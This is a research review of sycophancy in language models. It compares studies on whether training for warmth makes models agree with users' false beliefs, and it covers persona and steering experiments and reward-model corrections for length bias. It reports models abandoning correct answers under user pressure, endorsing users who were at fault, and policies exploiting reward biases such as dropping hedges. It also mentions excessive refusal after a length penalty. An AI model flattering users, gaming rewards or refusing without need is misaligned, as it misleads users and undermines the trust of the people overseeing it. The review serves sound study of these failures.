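Part of the disagreement over where sycophancy begins may come from how researchers measure it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers mixes how strongly a user's claim moves a model with how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose a user's objection halves a model's odds on its own answer. A model that was 60% sure drops to 43% and switches, while one that was 95% sure drops only to 90% and doesn't. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the objection moved both equally.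 According to the paper, later training changes how confident models are in their answers far more than how strongly a user's claim moves them.

The optimisation argument can hold even if earlier training produces most of the sycophancy. Earlier training sets the starting odds of agreement, and the reward then multiplies them. If the reward model favours correction, that multiplier can be less than one, which makes agreement less likely. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, by 5.4 and 5.8 points respectively, and best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

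Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. In the novel example it would be 0.366, and with a perfect detector of agreement, the model would give the agreeing answer 10% of the time, as it did before optimisation. They did not test the penalty in training. It also depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer only implies it. If the detector makes systematic errors, the policy can learn to exploit them.

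## Whether training for warmth causes sycophancy

Developers can also make a chatbot warmer without a reward model, by training it to imitate warm answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Nobody compares answers in this method, so a rater's preference for agreement cannot directly influence the training. If warm examples alone make a chatbot more sycophantic, better friendliness labels would not fully solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues reported such an effect in April 2026. In October, Shi and colleagues replied that much of the effect came from the training conversations, not from the warm tone.

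### Five models trained on warmer answers

Ibrahim and colleagues expected training for warmth to change other behaviour too. People often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodating behaviour probably occur together in the text that models learn from. Training a model to be warmer might therefore also make it more accommodating.

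To test this, the researchers used ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and donated. They sampled equally from six types of request, including factual questions, creative writing, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts, then trained five models on the rewritten answers. People rated the trained models as warmer than the originals.

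An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o was to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance, acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and add little length. The experiment therefore trained warmth and validation together and cannot show the effect of either alone. Examples that validate only the user's feelings could still teach a model to take the user's side more generally.

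The researchers tested the models on questions with checkable answers. They drew 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), and used all 125 questions about conspiracy theories from MASK. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded their answers. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, or expressed an emotion.

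The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised these rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Adjusted for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. The increase was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and 5.24 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot.

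When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This is the study's main evidence of sycophancy, but the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief. A regression in the earlier version puts the gap at 7.60 points in that case and 10.98 points when users stated a false belief. Only the 3.38-point difference reflects a greater tendency to give in to the user. The study is therefore stronger evidence that warmth training reduces accuracy than that it increases sycophancy.

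The effect also varied a good deal between models. The earlier version gives these figures for the extra errors of each warm model, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | User states a false belief | User is sad | Sad user states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
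| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

After warmth training, Llama-8B was about as accurate as before on plain questions but clearly less accurate when the user stated a false belief, as one would expect if it had become more sycophantic. Mistral-Small did not show this pattern when prompts lacked the emotional remark, because its warm version did badly whether or not the user stated a belief.

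Some errors in the published samples look sycophantic, but others are hard to explain as attempts to please anyone. A Mistral-Small model trained for warmth replied "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney as the Scottish National Party leader who resigned in July 2000, although he was the one who took over. A GPT-4o model trained for warmth, asked for the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, named the Second World War and then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

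### Controls for ability, length and style

Training on a small dataset can damage a model in ways unrelated to its style. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the problem.

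Length cannot explain the errors either. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, and the error rate was 0.32 points lower for every additional 100 characters. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about half a point. After adjustment for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

Refusals may account for some of the gap in the Llama models. The error rates on the medical test exclude refusals, and the original Llama-70B refused 633 of its 14,000 medical prompts while the warm version refused 50. If the warm model got all the extra questions it answered wrong, they would account for about four points of its error rate on that test. But Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small refused medical questions slightly more often after warmth training, so refusals can't explain why they became less accurate.

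In their most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold answers from the same conversations. GPT-4o made these by removing empathy, encouragement and words like "we" from the warm answers. After this training, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant. If the conversations themselves had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models would probably have become less accurate too.

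The researchers also put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, of models that had not been trained for warmth. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after training. In the earlier version, the warm prompt made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions but only 0.5 points more accurate when the user stated a false belief. Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. A false belief also increased its loss in all eight settings where the user added a remark about their mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so unsuitable training data cannot explain these results, which arguably makes them better evidence of sycophancy than the training results.

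### The same kind of conversations in their original tone

Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Shi and colleagues trained a model on the unaltered ShareGPT answers. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many, and prepared three versions. One kept the original answers, another rewrote them using Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and the third used an "adaptive" tone. The adaptive answers were direct on facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user was mistaken, professional on medical or legal matters, and warm only when the user wanted support.

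They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after training on the original and the warm answers:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, original tone | Llama-3.1-8B, warm | Qwen3-8B, original tone | Qwen3-8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), original tone | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
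| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Resisting the user's opinion | +0.5 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.3 |

Training on the original answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes far more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and its later tasks. ShareGPT conversations have several turns, while the tests are mostly single questions that require factual knowledge or reasoning.

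The warm tone seemed to lower scores on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 lost four points more than the versions with the original tone. However, only an exact match with the reference answer counted as correct, so a chatty paraphrase could be marked wrong.

Shi and colleagues' experiment seriously challenges the claim that warmth reduces accuracy, but its sycophancy results are much harder to interpret. The sycophancy test used 900 multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. In each, a user describes themselves and gives an opinion, and a model counts as sycophantic if it picks the matching answer. The models already did so about 94% to 96% of the time before warmth training, so the test could not have detected much of an increase. The questions also concern opinions, so agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake.

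### Matched data and a reward for empathy

If the mismatch caused the losses, training data closer to the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from sources such as school mathematics, medical exams and mental health counselling. GPT-4o answered every question once in a uniformly warm tone and once in the adaptive tone. With this training data, most of the losses disappeared. The uniformly warm version of Llama lost one point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

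One test by Shi and colleagues went the other way. They measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for instance when a user demands an article proving that the moon landings were a hoax. Uniformly warm training lowered the honesty score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. Adaptive training lowered it by 8 for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and raised it by 20 for Qwen3. In all three models, uniform warmth was worse for honesty than selective warmth. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' account better than the title of Shi and colleagues' paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, suggests.

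The comparison may not isolate the effect of tone. GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers from scratch, and the adaptive instructions called for firmness on 703 examples designed to reduce sycophancy, so those answers may have disagreed with users more often as well as more bluntly. The researchers also did not train a version on these data without a prescribed tone. Adaptive training raised the share of questions on which Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

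Shi and colleagues also added emotional remarks to 1,664 test questions, and did not find the fragility that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users. Averaged over sad, angry, happy and desperate remarks, the uniformly warm Llama lost five points on TriviaQA and at most one on TruthfulQA and MedQA. Honesty on MASK improved. The untrained Llama dropped most on medical reasoning, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed distressed users to crisis services without answering the question. However, Shi and colleagues' warm models were trained on the matched data, so they differ from Ibrahim and colleagues' models in more than one way.

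An appendix to the paper describes a single reinforcement learning run with an empathy reward, the closest either study comes to training on a friendliness signal. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote a short analysis and a reply for each of 3,000 prompts in which a user described an emotional situation. An LLM judge rated how well the analysis captured the user's feelings, how warm the reply was and whether it met the user's unspoken needs. The reward used the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. Ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

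The reward also penalised answers over 768 tokens and included a smaller term for general quality. The judge rated accuracy as part of that term, but had no reference answers. After 500 steps, the model's empathy rating for counselling answers had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score on TriviaQA had fallen from 35% to 29% and its honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. Its scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA were unchanged.

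Sycophancy hardly changed. The model resisted users' opinions on 3.1% of questions, down from 3.6%, a difference of four or five questions out of 900. The drop in honesty was seven or eight questions out of 125. These results only hint that an empathy reward can somewhat reduce accuracy and honesty, because they come from one run of one model, with no comparison run under a different reward.

### What each control can establish

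The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because the cold answers and the original answers test different things. Let D be the errors that come from training on the conversations in their original tone, W the further errors from making the answers warm, and C the further errors from making them cold. If these effects simply add up, then:

$$\text{warm training} = D + W, \qquad \text{cold training} = D + C$$

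Ibrahim and colleagues measured both sums. The difference, W − C, shows that warm and cold styles have different effects, but not how much harm the warmth did. Suppose warm training adds 7 points of error and cold training adds none. The conversations may have added nothing, with warmth adding all 7 points. Or the conversations may have added 5 points and warmth only 2, while the direct style of the cold answers removed 5. The second possibility is plausible because the cold version of Llama-70B made about 7 points fewer errors than the original model on plain questions.

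Shi and colleagues measured D, so they can estimate W by subtraction, and in their models W was close to zero on most tests. Their estimate is also flawed, because a language model rewrote the warm answers while the original answers were left unchanged. Rewriters tend to fix things that nobody asked them to fix, as Reber and colleagues found with typos. If the model also improved the ShareGPT answers, that would hide some of the harm from warmth. Llama's mathematics score fell by 14 points after training on the original answers but rose by 2 after training on the warm ones, which suggests that the rewriting changed more than the tone.

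Other differences make it risky to apply either study's result to the other. Shi and colleagues trained on far more data at twice the learning rate, so a mismatch could do more harm. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly did well on multiple choice too, and the damage appeared in their free-text answers.

Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in both studies. Shi and colleagues' explanation is most convincing for this model, because it was the only one whose general knowledge declined and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. For the larger models, the cold training remains reasonable evidence that the conversations did little harm. Warmth training probably makes such models less accurate in conversation, though by an uncertain amount. It probably also makes them somewhat more sycophantic, but the evidence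 for this is the extra 3.38 points and the system prompts. Scores on Shi and colleagues' test were too close to the limit to contradict it.

A better experiment would start from the 1,617 conversations and have one language model rewrite every answer in four styles: neutral, cold, warm without validation, and warm with validation. The answers would have similar lengths and make the same factual claims. Researchers would train the models from both studies on each set, repeat the training several times, and ask free-text questions with and without a false belief from the user. They would then compare how much the false belief raises the error rate after each kind of training. If the increase is the same after neutral and warm training, the warm tone does not cause sycophancy. If the increase is larger only when the warm answers contain validation, validation is the likelier cause, and developers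 could keep the rest of the warmth.

### Agreeable characters and steered models

Researchers can also study the question by asking a model to play a friendly character. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, each playing 275 characters that ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The model filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire about each character, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, to measure how agreeable the character was. It then answered, in character, 4,950 prompts that each gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program sorted the replies, mainly by keywords, into agreement, partial agreement and disagreement.

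In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.22 for MiniCPM4, and in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, it was −0.48. Part of the relationship comes from how agreeableness is measured. The cooperation items measure a preference for avoiding conflict, so a model playing a conflict-averse mediator stays in character when it agrees with the user. We could learn more about warmth from separate correlations for the sympathy items.

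Most of the models agreed with users less often when playing a character than when answering as ordinary assistants. Llama-3.1-8B agreed 36% of the time without a character and 5% on average with one. Nearly all of its characters were well below 36%, so even the agreeable ones were mostly less sycophantic than the default assistant. Gemma 3 1B was the main exception, with its rate rising from 37% to 59%. An agreeable character may therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one without being more sycophantic than the chatbot people normally use.

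*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tests how reducing sycophancy affects warmth. It uses steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it writes, with no further training. Steering the model away from sycophancy also made it much less warm, even when the researchers removed the sycophancy component from the warmth direction and steered towards warmth at the same time. Training data cannot explain this result, so the two qualities do seem to overlap inside the model. But the study uses Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of warmth, and if its warm examples also contained validating language, some of the lost warmth may be lost validation.

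## What happens when one bias is corrected at a time

Correcting a reward model can have side effects because the features it rewards often occur together. A policy that can no longer earn reward from one feature may start to rely on another, and the usual tests may not reveal the change.

### Four ways to correct a reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from every score:

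$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, with α at 0.001 per character. Suppose a reward model scores a 900-character answer 2.0 and a 300-character answer 1.5. The penalties are 0.9 and 0.3, so the new scores are 1.1 and 1.2, and the shorter answer now ranks higher. The penalty is the same for every reward model, however biased it is, so if a newer model already marks down long answers, they would be penalised twice.

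Huang and colleagues' own method, calibration, estimates how much length adds to a score and then removes that amount. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To correct the score of a 900-character answer, the developer averages the scores of many answers of about that length and subtracts the average. Suppose a 900-character answer scores 2.0 and a 300-character answer scores 1.5. If answers of about those lengths average 1.6 and 0.7, the calibrated scores are 0.4 and 0.8, which puts the short answer ahead. If both averages were the same, calibration would leave the long answer ahead, whereas the fixed penalty would still reverse the order.

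A refined version fits a line to the nearby scores and gives more weight to answers closer in length. Neither version requires retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested the corrections on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The refined version raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.93 for simple averaging and 2.18 for the fixed penalty.

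Calibration also assumes that long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. That assumption is doubtful for friendliness. If longer replies to grieving users really are warmer, the average score should rise with length, and subtracting that rise removes some of the reward for warmth.

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's activations instead of its scores. They use the direction-removal method that failed for agreement, but here they remove the direction that separates expanded solutions to mathematics problems from the originals. For example, suppose an answer's activations are (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with the direction, and the final layer computes the score from these new numbers. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but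 the calculation is the same.

This correction narrowed the gap between short and long solutions in the mathematics test. It also generalised to other questions, reducing the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues treat any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is generous, but the measured loss was only 0.8 points.

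Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on a mix of counterfactual pairs and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. To make the counterfactual pairs, they took comparisons from the Skywork data where neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired this rewritten loser with the original winner.

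The reward models' average miscalibration against human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, compared with only 3.4 points for length. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-like structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured sycophantic answers to begin with, so there was no excess to remove. The design also encourages overcorrection because the answer with the added feature loses in every new pair, so a reward model can learn to dislike the feature instead of matching people's preferences. However, the rise for sycophancy is weak evidence of harm because the human majority on those pairs was unreliable.

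### A correction that works on average but not within a question

Calibration can create a bias because it uses averages over answers to many different questions, while a policy in training learns from comparing answers to the same question. Suppose essays of about 2,000 characters score around 3, replies of about 200 characters to simple questions score around 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Scores then rise by 2 points over 1,800 characters across the whole set. Calibration subtracts this rise, so if one of two equally good essays is 450 characters longer, it loses 0.5 points more than the other.

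Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested calibration and direction removal on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the general questions were pooled, but among answers to the same question the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

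The table gives the within-question correlations for each reward model. It also gives the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often an LLM judge preferred the answer chosen by the corrected reward model to the one chosen by the original. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Correlation after calibration | Correlation after direction removal | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after direction removal |
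|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a slight preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On school mathematics it had the opposite effect, and all five models ended up favouring longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B also picked the correct solution less often after calibration, 67.9% of the time instead of 71.5%.

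Direction removal did better overall, although it made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse on general questions. The comparison may favour direction removal, because Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers and the researchers used the same calibration setting for every model. Most of the differences in win rate are also small. The contrast between the two correlations for calibration is the stronger result, because a developer who checked only the correlation across all questions would have concluded that length bias had almost disappeared.

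### When a length penalty changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that shifts a policy from one unwanted feature to another without improving its answers. To look for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

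They then tested the policies on new questions. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
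| Right answers abandoned after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused these changes.

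Sycophancy did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the policy abandoned right answers so often before training that there was little room for an increase. Their test measured only whether the policy gave in when a user questioned a factual answer, so it would have missed any effect of the penalty on praise, validation of feelings or endorsement of the user's actions.

Confidence may have risen because a policy can increase its reward by dropping hedges, whether or not its answers are likely to be correct. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty lowers those scores further because hedges add words. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, an eight-token hedge lowers the score by another 0.64 points.

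The term "substitution" may overstate how much of the damage this explanation accounts for. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Dropping a hedge does not make an answer wrong, so something else must have reduced accuracy. MMLU scores held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policies refused more questions.

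The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, probably because the four policies differed considerably. All the runs used one small model, one reward model and one set of training questions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can harm accuracy even when it works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the policy switched to exploiting confidence in particular.

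Earlier work by Miao and colleagues, summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, provides some support. The researchers applied the same kind of length penalty to three larger models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which a length penalty does not discourage. But the researchers did not measure how often the models refused without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

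### Why a length penalty might favour endorsement

For friendliness labels, the more worrying possibility is that a length penalty would lead a policy to take the user's side, because disagreeing kindly takes more words than endorsing what the user did. Suppose a user admits to reading her flatmate's diary, which he had left on the kitchen table. A chatbot can take her side by saying "Anyone would have looked." A considerate reply that disagrees might acknowledge her curiosity, explain why the diary was still private and suggest how to tell him.

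Lamparth and colleagues compared the lengths of 14,375 answers that other researchers had collected for the *Science* study of sycophantic advice. Eight models had written the answers to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be at fault, and an LLM judge had labelled 38.7% of the answers as endorsing the user's action. After adjustment for the model and the post, the endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), or perhaps twenty words.

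The link between sycophancy and answer length depended on how the researchers identified sycophancy. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and verdicts that cleared the user were not reliably linked to the length of the full answer. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72% of answers. The endorsement label is more relevant here because it describes the full answer, which is the text whose length the researchers measured.

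A small difference in length could matter after optimisation. With a length penalty of 0.001 points per character, a reply that is 124.5 characters shorter loses about 0.12 points less. Suppose the starting model endorses the user in 10% of its answers, those answers are shorter by this amount, and the two kinds of answer otherwise earn the same reward. If β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, then under the formula for the optimal policy, optimisation would multiply the odds of endorsement by about 3.5 and raise its probability to 28%.

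Lamparth and colleagues do not show that this happens. Their length data come from existing answers, and their training runs did not measure endorsement. A policy could also save words by shortening its disagreement or cutting repetition. In other settings, a penalty on length might instead reduce sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

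### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually check a correction by scoring the same set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved elsewhere. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof uses a simple imaginary case in which answers have three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds all three. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are unrelated.

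Now suppose developers use this reward model to train four different starting models. In each model's own answers, length may be correlated with confidence or quality. A reward for length also increases any feature that tends to accompany it, and removing the reward ends that increase. The changes caused by the correction are therefore:

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

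Here ρ_LC is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and ρ_LQ is the correlation between length and quality. With β at 1, the four models might give these results:

| ρ_LC | ρ_LQ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another feature has shifted |
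| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same test score because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same. The difference appears only in the policies' own answers. Substitution is defined broadly to include any shift in another unwanted feature. In the third row, for example, confidence falls, which many developers would welcome if the policy had been overconfident. With a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise instead.

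A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome by comparing answers from policies trained with and without the correction. They need the average quality of the answers and the average level of every unwanted feature. The proof is short because the researchers define the outcomes by these averages. The averages are hard to measure in practice because friendliness has no agreed measure of true quality and nobody can list every feature a policy might exploit. Checking length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out a shift only among those three features.

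Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

Despite the theorem, a good score on a fixed test is some evidence of a reward model's quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised policies against them. The reward models' test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar test scores can still produce quite different policies.

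### What developers would need to report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that its correction succeeded. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained policy but did not adequately check for shifts in other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

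Some of the 30 corrections may have worked despite these figures, since a method can work even if its developers never measured confidence. Papadatos and Freedman, for example, corrected for sycophancy by training a detector on a reward model's activations and subtracting its output from the reward. With one reward model, choosing the best of up to 32 answers had increased sycophantic feedback, and the correction reversed this. However, they did not measure whether the chosen answers were otherwise as good, so the correction may also have removed deserved praise.

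The review ends in a practical checklist for developers who correct a reward model:

- **Test the policy's answers.** Use the original and corrected reward models in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and compare the quality of the resulting answers. The judge of quality should not rely on the same criteria as the reward.
- **Measure other features.** Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, including those the correction does not target.
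- **Compare answers to the same question.** A correlation across all questions can disappear while the bias within each question remains or grows.
- **Report the spread of the scores.** A correction can change the spread, and with it the effect of β, without changing the ranking.
- **Use at least two unrelated starting models.** The same correction can help one and harm another.
- **Try weaker corrections if quality falls.** If a partial correction improves the answers, the full one went too far. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

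Whether a correction improves friendliness also depends on how a developer defines warmth. If correcting for agreement makes a chatbot validate users' feelings less often, a developer who counts validation as warmth could record a loss of quality, while another could record a success.

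## Labels and tests that separate warmth from agreement

A developer who corrects a finished reward model has to guess what its raters were rewarding. The developer can avoid some of this guesswork by labeling warmth and agreement separately and testing the chatbot for failures in each.

### Separate names without separate measurements

The obvious first step is to rate each quality on its own scale. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combining ratings from eight datasets to train ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named outputs, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. A second, smaller network weights each output according to the user's question.

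All 19 outputs are weighted sums of the same internal numbers, and most turned out to be highly correlated with the one for verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each λ so that the adjusted output had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. For example, if standardised helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of 0.6, λ would be about 0.6. Like the calibration method for length, this removes a correlation across many questions but could leave one among answers to the same question.

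An informal online analysis of ArmoRM reported correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 between its safety output and its outputs for honesty, harmlessness and truthfulness. These figures are hard to trust because the model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists no harmlessness output. The analysis may have mislabeled the outputs.

Safe answers may really tend to be honest, so even accurate figures would not prove that the outputs measure the same thing. Sunkavalli makes a similar point about essays. The LLM judges' raw sub-scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, mainly because good essays are good in several ways. After allowing for this, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26.

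LLM judges can also mix up qualities when they rate them together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on criteria judged one at a time with verdicts on the same criteria judged in a list. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Repeating the same request gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so chance cannot explain the changes. With just three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, all the scores matched for 41% of the answers.

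A form that asks about warmth, correctness and clarity together could let one rating affect another. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a kind tone can raise the answer's correctness score even when warmth is rated separately.

### A reward with visible weights

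In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) defined the whole reward as a weighted list of behaviours. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how the chatbot should behave, and had Claude turn it into 329 items, each with a scoring scale. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback, for instance, are separate items, so a developer can discourage both. The experiments used 89 items, mostly ones on which the answers differed enough to be informative.

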